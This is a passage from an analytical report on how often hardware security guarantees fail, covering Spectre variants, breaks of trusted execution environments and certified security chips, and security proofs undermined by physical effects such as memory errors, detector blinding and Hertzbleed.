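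Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, dates the flaw to late 2018, when Intel introduced eIBRS, so the guarantee lasted about six and a half years. Intel released a fix, and its *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports no slowdown beyond the normal variation between test runs.

Other defences clear or isolate the prediction machinery shortly before the processor uses it. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT published TONTOU, an attack that exploits the gap between this step and the machinery's use. Computers constantly pause to handle routine tasks, and a pause during the gap can contaminate the machinery again. In AMD's defence, Safe RET, the gap is only two instructions long, usually tens of nanoseconds.

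Gordon reports that the attack read protected memory on an AMD system at about five bytes per second and copied the file of password data in half of the attempts. The tests covered four generations of Intel and AMD processors. A protection built into newer Intel processors held on one generation and failed on another, so a buyer cannot assume that two products with the same named defence are equally secure.

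Branch Target Reuse, a Spectre v2 variant published in September 2026, affects software that generates machine code while it runs, such as the engines that run scripts in web browsers. When an engine replaces old code with new, the processor may keep predictions about the old code and briefly start the new code at the wrong place. *Branch Target Reuse* (VUSec, 2026) reports a complete attack on Linux that leaked eight bytes per second on recent Intel processors, despite all enabled defences. The VUSec researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam also found an attack on the Firefox engine feasible, but a working browser attack would take more research. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Intel, AMD and Arm as affected.

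The vendors placed responsibility for both flaws partly or wholly with software. According to CybersecAsia, AMD said TONTOU appears to be associated with the way Linux integrates Safe RET, though AMD also issued a patch. The hardware vendors told VUSec that suitable protections already existed and that software developers should apply them. Users are exposed whether the fault lies in hardware or software, but where it lies determines whether the flaw is counted as a hardware vulnerability.

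LoongLeak, which CISPA researchers presented in August 2026, is a more basic failure in processors from the Chinese company Loongson. A program without special rights can recover data that other programs left in the cache, including disk encryption keys. This works even inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to be sealed off from its host. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) describes software fixes as infeasible, so owners can only replace the processor or turn off a performance feature.

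Accounts of LoongLeak conflict on which models are affected. SC Media reports that Loongson fixed the flaw in the 3A6000, while *В процессорах Loongson для Linux-систем обнаружили аппаратную утечку данных из L1-кеша* (2026), a Russian news report, lists both the 3A6000 and the older 3A5000 as vulnerable. Neither attributes the leak to speculative execution, so LoongLeak may not belong to the Spectre family.

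| Guarantee | In use since | Public break | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors keep programs out of the operating system's memory | 1995 | January 2018 (Meltdown) | 22 years |
| AMD's Zen processors keep division results private | 2017 | April 2026 (FP-DSS) | 9 years |
| Intel's eIBRS separates predictions by privilege | Late 2018 | May 2025 | 6.5 years |
| Loongson's 3A5000 keeps programs' cached data apart | 2021 | August 2026 (LoongLeak) | 5 years |
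| AMD's Safe RET clears predictions in time | 2023 | August 2026 (TONTOU) | 3 years |
| Code-generating engines confine untrusted code | No clear date | September 2026 (Branch Target Reuse) | Unknown |

The two purpose-built defences, eIBRS and Safe RET, failed much sooner than the original guarantee, probably because many more people were looking for flaws by then. But the table includes only guarantees that have been broken, so adding defences that still hold would raise the average time to failure.

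### Two vendors' totals

In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) writes that only one externally discovered side-channel issue in Intel products released since early 2023 has required an update to an existing defence. He also writes that AMD disclosed ten externally discovered hardware vulnerabilities in its newest platforms over the same period.

Bryant is a senior director at Intel, and his two figures measure different things. The Intel figure includes only side channels that forced an update, while the AMD figure includes hardware vulnerabilities of every kind. Several of the five AMD flaws he describes in detail have little to do with physical effects. One of them, EntrySign, arose because several generations of processors used an example key printed in a public standards document. Bryant wrote in May 2026, before TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse. Branch Target Reuse might not have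 counted in the Intel figure anyway, because the vendors consider their existing protections sufficient.

According to his article, Intel fixed 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all found by its own researchers. This supports his claim that the company searches hard, and it means a count of outside discoveries for that year would have missed all 21.

No independent body appears to publish a comparable count by vendor. The nearest substitute is probably Hassan and colleagues' table of 15 studies of speculative attacks, which marks the platforms each one covers. One of the 15 is a 2015 cache attack that predates Spectre. Intel appears in 14 studies, AMD in six and Arm in two, which reverses Bryant's ranking. The table is also a poor guide to security, because it reflects which machines researchers chose to attack.

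A fair comparison would run the same tests on every vendor's processors, as *TREVEX* did. Even then, the count depends on what is treated as a single flaw. *TREVEX* reported a second AMD finding as new because it did not need the unusual input numbers that the known attack seemed to require. AMD assigned the finding to a vulnerability it had registered in 2021, so the official total did not change.

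### Estimating the flaws that remain

A new discovery proves that earlier searches were incomplete, but not by how much. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, the total is roughly

*a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one search finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, including six of the first 12. The second search found half of the flaws already known, so it seems to catch about half of all flaws, and there should be about 20 in total. Together the two searches have found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered.

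The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find, but neither is true of processor audits. Tools that share templates tend to miss the same flaws, so their findings overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. A tool's success rate on known flaws is biased in the same way. TREVEX's design draws on earlier attacks, so its reliable detection of those attacks does not show what share of unknown ones it would catch.

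Each tool also searches for only some kinds of flaws. TREVEX looks for data that flows where it should not, whereas TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse, both made public within five months of the *TREVEX* paper, manipulate the processor's predictions about which instructions come next. A clean result from one tool is therefore little evidence against other kinds of flaws.

Public counts of processor flaws also lag behind private knowledge. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on testing the boundaries between programs, was accepted for a 2025 conference, but an embargo delayed its publication until May 2026.

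Few people seem to search for processor flaws and publish what they find. CISPA researchers contributed to TREVEX, the RISC-V audit, LoongLeak and StackWarp (one of the five AMD flaws Bryant describes). Trujillo led the 2023 attack that prompted AMD to introduce Safe RET, and three years later he helped defeat that defence. If a few such groups moved to other topics, the number of newly reported flaws would fall even if no processor had become safer.

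Each new generation of processors can add flaws, and old ones can stay exploitable long after their discovery. *Rain* (2026) describes an attack that used only known vulnerabilities to steal a web server's secret key from another customer's virtual machine in a major commercial cloud. The attack took 15 hours on average.

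## Case series: certified security chips and trusted execution environments

Certified security chips and trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the best available material for estimating how often newly discovered physical effects break security guarantees, although nobody has a full list of the attacks that failed. Manufacturers state which secrets these products will keep from which attackers, which they rarely do for ordinary processors. Each guarantee has a start date, and researchers attack the products regularly.

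### What a certificate covers

Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products, began around 2000. A manufacturer chooses a set of security functions and a level of scrutiny, usually from a ready-made protection profile like the one for bank card chips. An independent laboratory checks the product against them, and a national authority issues the certificate. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

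The scheme focuses on how the manufacturer develops the product, on the assumption that a sound process usually produces a secure result. Laboratories also search for weaknesses themselves, at one of five levels of thoroughness, and can read source code that outside researchers never see.

A certificate applies to one version of a product under stated conditions, and those conditions can be surprisingly mild. Janovsky and colleagues mention an analysis of a certified version of Windows from 2004, whose evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intent.

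### How EUCLEAK worked

The YubiKey 5 contains an Infineon security chip certified at the highest grade. Much like a bank card, it signs a challenge from a website with a key that should never leave the chip.

For each signature, the chip also draws a fresh random number, uses it once and discards it. In simplified form, it computes

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *d* is the secret key, *k* is the random number and *h* is a fingerprint of the message. The values *r* and *s* form the signature, which anyone may see. An outsider therefore has one equation with two unknowns. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the equation for *d*.

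The weak point was the division by *k*. Infineon's library used a version of Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainders, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had expected some leakage and multiplied *k* by another random number to blind it, but that number was too short to hide *k*.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) needed a few minutes with the device and had to open its plastic case so that a probe could reach the chip. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and he estimated that better software would cut this to less than one hour.

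A thief would also have to repeat the measurements for each website, because each has its own key, and would usually need the victim's password as well. To avoid suspicion, the thief would have to repair the case before returning the device, a step Roche did not study. He advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys because they still protect against phishing. But the YubiKey attack was much quicker than NinjaLab's 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key, which took about ten hours with the device.

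Roche warned the companies on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware on 6 May. By late July, Infineon had a working fix that used a longer random number. Neither change helps existing YubiKeys, because their firmware cannot be updated. Some large card manufacturers write their own libraries, so the flaw does not affect every card with an Infineon chip.

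### Why about 80 evaluations missed it

Roche's survey of public records lists 77 certification reports and 27 reports on smaller updates for the chip families concerned, dated from 2010 to 2024. These evaluations were probably far from independent, since successive ones covered closely related chips and versions of the same library. They are therefore probably much weaker evidence that the flaw was well hidden than the same number of independent searches would be.

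The uneven timing was easy to see. Roche noticed it early and was surprised to find it in such a sensitive operation, but turning it into an attack took much longer. He did most of the initial analysis in early 2022 and developed a first version of the attack in spring 2023, but it didn't work, and he closed the project that summer. He reopened it in early 2024 and succeeded in March. A laboratory with a deadline could easily have stopped for good in 2023, and the guarantee would still look intact.

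Specialists also had some reason to trust the algorithm. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that called it safe as far as its authors knew, because nobody had published a side-channel attack on it. One widely used software library had adopted it to protect against side channels. The chip's evaluators may also have thought it was safe. The chip's written guarantee explicitly covered leakage, so EUCLEAK broke that guarantee as well as the one people relied on.

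### Flaws across thousands of certificates

Janovsky and colleagues studied the whole Common Criteria scheme. They collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the certified products to the US National Vulnerability Database. The software found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates (5.4 percent) and 274 archived ones (7.4 percent).

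These shares are probably too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates, or 13 percent, to any product in the database. The 362 with vulnerabilities make up 53 percent of those 684, but that figure is probably too high, because products tend to enter such a database when somebody reports a flaw. The true share could lie almost anywhere between 7 and 53 percent. The researchers also checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct.

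Products evaluated more strictly tended to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but about as many of them. A product's overall assurance level had a correlation of −0.28 with the average severity of its vulnerabilities and −0.02 with their number. About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some manufacturers may have fixed these flaws before certification, but one did not fix three of them until three years afterward.

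These statistics are of little use for estimating how often physical attacks succeed. The most common weakness was the buffer overflow, a programming error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Smartcards are the certified products most exposed to physical attack, but the researchers found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates. They left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis because that industry does not report flaws mainly through the database, so the study gives no usable rate for them.

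ROCA, a mathematical flaw discovered in 2017 in how Infineon's library generated RSA keys, shows how hard it is to count broken products. An official notice in June named two affected products. By following references between certificates, Janovsky and colleagues could trace more than a hundred others from those two, but not Estonia's national identity card, which used a different certified chip. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the card.

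### What a TEE promises

Security chips do a few simple tasks, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to protect whole programs on a fast processor that somebody else controls. Intel's SGX, launched in 2015, protects part of a program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect entire virtual machines.

Users also need a way to check that the protection is switched on, which attestation is meant to provide. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. The processor loads the hospital's program into a protected area and computes a fingerprint of the code, which changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key that should never leave the hardware. The hospital checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved, and sends the records only if both checks pass.

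An attacker who extracts one signing key can use an ordinary, unprotected computer to issue convincing attestations. The original SGX scheme made this worse. To protect privacy, it hid which processor had signed, so one broken machine could undermine trust in many others.

Attestation also does not reveal where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could make a customer check a genuine server and then send the data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation statement to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected WhatsApp's Private Processing system, among others. It was an error in the protocol's design and involved no physical effect.

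### The SGX record

*SoK: SGX.Fail*, a survey by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, groups the published attacks on SGX into 29 kinds. It assigns responsibility for 15 of them to the developers of the protected software, 13 to Intel and one to neither. For example, developers have to write constant-time code so that memory access patterns do not reveal secrets.

The survey gives dates for 12 of the kinds assigned to Intel, from 2018 to 2023, about two a year. Eight leak data through the processor's internal storage, such as its caches, and some of these use speculative execution. The other four involve power or voltage. In Plundervolt, software lowers the processor's voltage until it makes mistakes that reveal a key. In PLATYPUS, the attacker reads the processor's own energy meter and so needs no equipment.

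A processor's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist future ones. Excluding two kinds of attack that Intel considers out of scope, its Rocket Lake processors from 2021 were immune to all seven published before that year and vulnerable to all three published afterwards.

Intel can repair many such flaws with updates, but the updates spread slowly. SGX is designed not to rely on the operating system, so the updates have to come through the BIOS, the computer's start-up software. For six important vulnerabilities, six motherboard manufacturers took about 52 days to cover half of their products.

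Van Schaik and colleagues also broke two commercial products that relied on SGX. The Secret network, a blockchain worth about $150 million in October 2022, used SGX to keep transactions private. The researchers registered their own server and extracted a master secret shared by every machine in the network, which let them decrypt its private data, though they tested this only on their own transactions. PowerDVD, a film player, used SGX to protect the keys for high-definition discs. The researchers were able to extract those keys because PowerDVD still trusted computers without the latest updates.

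### The record to November 2026

In the table, "software" means the attacker controls the server's system software. TEEs are meant to withstand such an attacker. "Microarchitectural" means the cause lies in how the processor organises its work internally. The SGX entries up to 2023 follow the survey's grouping.

| Date | Event | Cause | Access needed | Excluded by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
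| 2015 | Intel launches SGX | | | |
| 2018 | Foreshadow (SGX) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |
| 2019 | MDS and SA-00219 (SGX) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |
| 2019 | Plundervolt and V0LTpwn (SGX) | Physical: voltage | Software | No |
| 2020 | CacheOut and CrossTalk (SGX) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |
| 2020 | PLATYPUS (SGX) | Physical: power use | Software | No |
| 2021 | AMD launches SEV-SNP | | | |
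| 2021 | VoltPillager (SGX) | Physical: voltage | Hardware | Yes |
| 2022 | MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak (SGX) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |
| 2022 | Frequency throttling (SGX) | Physical: power use | Software | Yes |
| 2023 | Intel launches TDX | | | |
| 2023 | Downfall (SGX) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |
| Autumn 2025 | Battering RAM (SGX, SEV-SNP) and WireTap (SGX) | Design trade-off | Hardware and software | Yes |
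| October 2025 | TEE.fail (SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP) | Design trade-off | Hardware and software | Yes |
| January 2026 | StackWarp (SEV-SNP) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |
| September 2026 | DDRop (SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP) | Design trade-off | Hardware and software | Yes |
| November 2026 | Mior (SEV-SNP) | Design error | Software and an add-in card | No |
| November 2026 | Skyfall (SEV-SNP) | Microarchitectural | Software | No |

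The table contains 19 breaks, counting Plundervolt and V0LTpwn as one, as in the survey. Physical effects caused only four of them, and all four are variants of the power analysis and fault injection that researchers described in the 1990s, so none is a new class. The table is incomplete, particularly for SEV-SNP before 2025.

### Interposers and a protection that Intel dropped

Like TEE.fail, the Battering RAM, WireTap and DDRop attacks place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. The interposer can be used to observe or disturb the data that passes through it. That data is encrypted, so observing it should reveal nothing useful.

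*An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) explains that the first version of SGX encrypted memory and also detected when somebody replaced current data with an old copy, a property called freshness. It encrypted equal values differently, so an observer could not recognise a repeated value. Newer designs gave up freshness to protect the much larger amounts of memory that cloud customers need.

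TEE.fail exploits memory encryption that always encrypts the same data in the same place to the same value, which lets an attacker compile a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings (Intel, 2025). The attack takes about three minutes, according to an account quoted by Schneier. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA's protected graphics processors rely on Intel and AMD virtual machines as an anchor of trust, so the researchers could break the processors' attestation too.

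In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited the missing freshness protection by making a server's memory silently discard new data, so the processor kept using the old data, which still decrypted correctly. On TDX, they switched another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode that exposed its memory, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt. They also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one, so it passed attestation. A stronger optional mode of TDX blocks the debugging attack but not the forged attestation.

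These attacks relied on physics that was already well understood. Engineers knew how to provide freshness, and Intel had sold products that did so. The cost of the equipment changed most. Earlier work had put it at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail set-up cost under $1,000, and the parts for DDRop cost $159, excluding development and assembly. A designer who left out a protection because attacks seemed too expensive would have been wrong within a few years.

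### Attacks that needed no tampering with memory

The other attacks of 2026 fall within AMD's threat model. *StackWarp* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect a program inside a protected virtual machine by interfering with the part of the processor that tracks the program's place in memory. According to SecurityWeek, AMD rated the flaw low severity and said patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025. The researchers maintained that it could expose keys and passwords.

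The Mior attack exploits an error in how SEV-SNP starts up. A security processor on the chip fills in a table that records who owns each piece of memory. The ETH Zurich team redirected these writes to a device it controlled, so part of the real table stayed empty and the start-up checks still passed. The host could then read and change protected memory or forge attestation (*Mior*, 2026).

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor. The team had to modify the server's BIOS, but AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted.

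Skyfall recovers data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache when it fails to start. It builds on a group of AMD flaws made public in July 2025, and *SKYFALL* attributes it partly to gaps in the fixes for those flaws. The researchers recovered a disk encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause at the right moment. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August, but server manufacturers were still waiting for some of the firmware in November.

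### Whether "out of scope" is a fair reply

The documents support Intel and AMD's position that the interposer attacks are out of scope. *Security Highlight* (2025), published by the electronics testing company Keysight, also says that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks.

Many well-informed people nevertheless believed that trusted execution environments protect data from attackers with physical access. Kisand and Randmets, who work for the Estonian security company Cybernetica, mention in their report for software architects that newer memory encryption leaves some hardware attacks out of scope, yet they also describe SGX as protecting against attackers with "privileged and even physical access". In September 2026, after TEE.fail, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* still said that someone with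 physical access to a server using TDX or SEV-SNP sees only scrambled data.

These examples are not a survey of customers, but what companies built is stronger evidence. PowerDVD used SGX to keep film decryption keys from the computer's owner, who can open the case at any time. The Secret network let outsiders contribute servers that stayed in their own possession. Neither design makes much sense if physical access defeats the protection.

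Data centre staff could install an interposer, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could also tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could compel access. Relying on the provider's guards and cameras would require the trust that a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary. Attestation can't rule out an interposer, and a forged attestation may come from a machine that was never in a guarded building.

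KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier, related attack from 2024, though they declined to fix Battering RAM.

The dispute affects the base rate less than its intensity suggests. Vendors excluded six of the 19 breaks in the table from their guarantees. Without those six, the rate falls by about a third. The other 13 defeated guarantees that the vendors accepted as theirs.

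### How far these products represent other hardware

TEEs probably fail more often than most hardware because they are meant to withstand more. An attacker may control the operating system and restart or interrupt a program at will, and TEEs share caches and other parts with untrusted software. Roche describes security chips, by contrast, as deliberately simple, with few functions, so that there is less to attack and check.

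Fewer breaks have been published for security chips than for TEEs, but this may partly be because the chips are harder to study. Their designs are secret, their manufacturers seldom use public databases, and EUCLEAK took a specialist laboratory two years, with long pauses. TEEs run on servers that any research group can buy. The difference in the number of published breaks therefore overstates the difference in security by an unknown amount.

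The TEE breaks are not independent. Researchers at KU Leuven worked on Battering RAM and DDRop, ETH Zurich contributed to DDRop, Mior and Skyfall, and Georgia Tech and Purdue contributed to the SGX survey, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each result gave the next team methods and a reason to continue. The burst of breaks in 2025 and 2026 may show that a few groups had become very good at this, so projecting their pace onto products they have never examined would be risky.

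Most ordinary hardware is never tested in an evaluation laboratory, and its designers often have no written list of threats. A cheap network card could therefore be much weaker than a bank card and still have no published break. These case series are most informative about products that make a specific security promise, protect something valuable and attract skilled attackers. TEEs proposed for governing AI systems would fit that description closely.

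## Security proofs whose physical assumptions failed

The laboratories that evaluated Infineon's chips could test only the attacks their staff had thought of. A mathematical proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, as long as they fit its model, which is a simplified description of the machine and of what an attacker can do.

A proof that an intruder may need 10,000 guesses to open the lock with the four-digit code would be valid. But it would assume that the lock reveals only whether a guess is right, and the real lock also reveals how long it took to check the guess. When a physical attack breaks a proven system, the theorem usually remains true but doesn't apply to the device. The developers of seL4, a small operating system core with a well-known security proof, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

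### Heated memory and type-safe programs

The Java virtual machine is software that runs programs its user may not trust. It protects the rest of the computer by checking each program before it starts. Every item of data has a type, such as a number or a reference to a place in memory, and the virtual machine rejects any program that might use one type as another. This prevents a program from turning a number into a reference and using it to reach data it was not given.

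Researchers had proved this type system sound, meaning that a program that passes the type check never breaks its rules while running. Computers had checked the proofs for parts of the language. But Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) point out in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* that all the proofs assumed the computer carries out its instructions faithfully. If a bit flips in memory, a program can read back a different value from the one it wrote.

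"Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine" (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes a program that passes the Java virtual machine's type check and then waits for a memory error to flip a bit. The program fills memory with copies of one reference, so a flipped bit will probably make one of them point to the wrong place. That place is likely to hold data of a different type, and the program can use the mismatch to take control of the virtual machine.

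Govindavajhala and Appel calculated that about 70 percent of single-bit errors in the program's memory would let it take over a virtual machine. When they flipped random bits anywhere in a computer's memory, the program took over IBM's virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials (33 percent). They then heated the memory chips with a lamp until errors appeared. They had predicted a 71 percent chance that the program would take over before the computer crashed, and the results of about 15 attempts roughly matched this.

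In 2001, Jun Xu and colleagues estimated that an error in the code of ssh, a remote login program, would compromise it only about 0.1 percent of the time. Few errors in somebody else's program are useful to an attacker, but Govindavajhala and Appel wrote their own program so that they could exploit almost any error.

"Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine" (2003) describes an attack that caused memory errors by opening the computer's case and heating the chips. Without physical access, an attacker might have had to wait months for a natural error. The paper recommended error-correcting memory, which it estimated might add 3 percent to the cost of a PC, but warned that this was not a complete defence. Rowhammer later allowed software to cause the errors, and researchers got past error correction too.

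### Quantum keys and ordinary detectors

Quantum key distribution lets two parties agree on a secret key by sending single particles of light, or photons. Its security is supposed to rest on the laws of physics instead of the difficulty of a calculation. In the standard scheme, the sender randomly picks one of two ways to encode each bit, and the receiver randomly picks one of two corresponding ways to measure each photon. They then compare their choices in public and keep only the bits where the choices match.

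An eavesdropper who measures the photons and sends on replacements has to guess how to measure each one. Half the guesses are wrong, and after a wrong guess the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the bits the two parties keep contain errors. The two parties compare a sample, notice the errors and discard the key.

All proofs of this guarantee make assumptions about the equipment, as Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010) note in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*. The usual detector operates at such a high voltage that a single photon sets off a large current, which the system records as a click. Bright light lowers that voltage, so the detector behaves like an ordinary light meter and clicks only when a pulse exceeds a certain brightness.

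An eavesdropper can exploit this by measuring each photon and sending on a bright pulse instead of a new photon. If the receiver measures the same way the eavesdropper did, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which registers it. Otherwise the pulse splits between two detectors, and neither half is bright enough to register. The receiver therefore records only results that the eavesdropper already has, and the errors that would reveal the eavesdropping never appear. Half the pulses go unrecorded, but such systems normally lose more light than that.

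Lydersen and colleagues took full control of the detectors in two commercial systems, one from ID Quantique and one from MagiQ Technologies. They designed a complete eavesdropping device for them but did not build it, partly because researchers had already tested such a device on a 290-metre experimental link. This evidence strongly suggests, but does not demonstrate, that an eavesdropper could steal a whole key from the commercial systems.

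The experiment was consistent with quantum mechanics, and ordinary electronics explained how these detectors behaved in bright light. *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (2008) had also given a warning two years earlier.

ID Quantique introduced countermeasures, while MagiQ said it had discontinued its product. Lydersen and colleagues thought some control pulses might be too faint for a light meter at the receiver's entrance to detect, and they wanted the proofs to account for the meter, even though it seemed an adequate defence against blinding. Researchers later disputed how well such detectors resist bright light and were still proposing defences in *Countermeasure against tailored bright illumination attack for DPS-QKD* (2013).

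### Constant-time code on processors that react to data

Constant-time code, the main defence since Kocher's timing attacks, never lets a secret influence which instruction runs next or which memory address the program uses. If each instruction also takes the same time whatever data it handles, the running time cannot depend on a secret.

Modern processors change speed to stay within limits on power and heat, and their power use depends slightly on the data they process. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that under heavy load these differences affect the speed. One Intel processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 billion cycles a second, and spent more time at the lower speed when the data contained more ones. A task of 4.4 billion cycles takes one second at the higher speed and about 1.02 seconds at the lower. A program can therefore reveal something about its data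 even if it always uses the same number of cycles.

The researchers used this to attack SIKE, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers. They sent inputs that made the calculation get stuck on zeros for one value of a key bit but not the other. Processing zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster and responded sooner. Over a network, they recovered complete keys from Cloudflare's constant-time version of SIKE in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89 hours.

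Cryptographers already knew that someone measuring the power directly could detect these zeros. Patrick Longa (2022) called the remote leak "novel (and alarming)" in *HertzBleed*, a post on a NIST mailing list. Power analysis and timing attacks had both been public for more than 20 years, but few people seem to have considered that a processor might turn differences in power into differences in timing.

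The project's website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reports that Intel and AMD did not plan to update their processors. Cloudflare and Microsoft added a check on incoming messages, which slowed the affected step by 5 and 11 percent respectively. By April 2023 mathematicians had also broken SIKE itself through an unrelated weakness. The leak also affects other methods, including ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme.

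GoFetch, published in 2024, defeats the rule against using secrets as memory addresses. Processors try to save time by fetching data before a program needs it. Most predict what to fetch only from the addresses a program has already used, but some Apple processors also examine the contents of memory and, when a value looks like an address, fetch the data stored there. These processors can therefore use a secret as an address even if the program never does.

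In *GoFetch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues chose inputs that made a value inside the calculation look like an address only if they had guessed part of the key correctly. They could then tell from the cache whether the processor had loaded data from that address. They report extracting keys from four constant-time programs, two of them designed to resist quantum computers.

Earlier researchers had discovered this feature of Apple's processors but thought it was activated only by a pattern of memory use that is rare in cryptographic software. Chen and colleagues found that reading a single item could activate it. The OpenSSL project, which maintains one of the four programs, replied that attacks by other software on the same machine were outside its threat model. According to the *GoFetch* website, programmers can turn the feature off on Apple's M3 chip, but the equivalent setting does not turn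 it off on the M1 and M2.

Hertzbleed is a physical effect in the strict sense under the simulation test that separates Rowhammer from Spectre, but GoFetch is not. Both are best counted as variants of known leaks, since timing, power and cache leaks were all already known.

The rule has existed in several versions. Billy Bob Brumley compares them in a 2026 survey, *SoK*, and concludes that attackers eventually exploited every relaxation of the strict version.

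| Version of the rule | Introduced | Assumption that failed | Public break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets may decide which memory address a program reads | 2004–2005 | Every memory access takes equally long | Cache attacks, by 2005 |
| Secrets may decide which part of a small block of cached data a program reads | 2005 | Nobody can tell accesses within one block apart | CacheBleed, 2016 |
| Secrets may not influence addresses at all | 2004–2006 | Speed and fetching do not depend on data | Hertzbleed, 2022; GoFetch, 2024 |

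Intel promoted the version that CacheBleed defeated, although the researchers behind the strict rule had warned against it. That version lasted 11 years. The assumption was disputed from the start, so a buyer could have identified the risk without discovering anything new.

Kocher had warned that compilers could undo the protections in constant-time code. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that a common compiler had turned correct source code for a new encryption standard into instructions that depended on a secret, a flaw that a check of the source code alone would have missed.

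### The written assumptions of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) gave a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. On some processors, later proofs cover the finished machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs establish that programs cannot change or learn data without permission, though not on every platform.

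The project publishes its remaining assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it runs within its operating conditions, and that it behaves as the formal model predicts. They also assume that the start-up code, about 1,200 lines, works correctly, and that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved.

The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the project says, "We know this not to be the case". The proof covers data stored in the kernel but not timing. The project also acknowledges that its predictions fail if a cosmic ray changes memory. Rowhammer also changes memory, so on a computer running seL4 it would leave the user unprotected even though the proof was still valid.

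Such a list lets a buyer focus on a few questions instead of reviewing thousands of lines of code. But the assumption that "the hardware works correctly" covers every effect described in the earlier sections without naming most of them, so a buyer who had never heard of Rowhammer would not learn from the list to ask about it.

### Proofs that allow for leaks

Leakage-resilient cryptography assumes that devices leak information, and its designers prove that a system stays secure if the leak stays within a set limit. For example, if a 256-bit key leaks two bits each time a device uses it, 128 uses could reveal the whole key. If the device replaces the key after ten uses, an attacker learns at most 20 bits of any one key. The designer still has to prove that the attacker cannot combine what leaks from successive keys.

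These proofs also make physical assumptions. Many rely on Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin's principle that "only computation leaks information", which *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers* (2015) describes as the basis of perhaps the most popular line of research. Halderman and colleagues provided a counterexample by recovering keys that were not in use from memory after its power was cut. Some models do allow for leaks from stored data, and *Thinking Inside The Box* (2024) explains the distinction. *Classical leakage resilience from fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2014) uses techniques that protect quantum computers from errors, but the resulting circuits are secure only against specified kinds of leak.

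Research on leakage-resilient computation continues, with recent work such as *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026). But a theorem cannot establish that a particular chip leaks less than the limit it assumes. Somebody has to measure the chip, and they will measure only the channels they know about.

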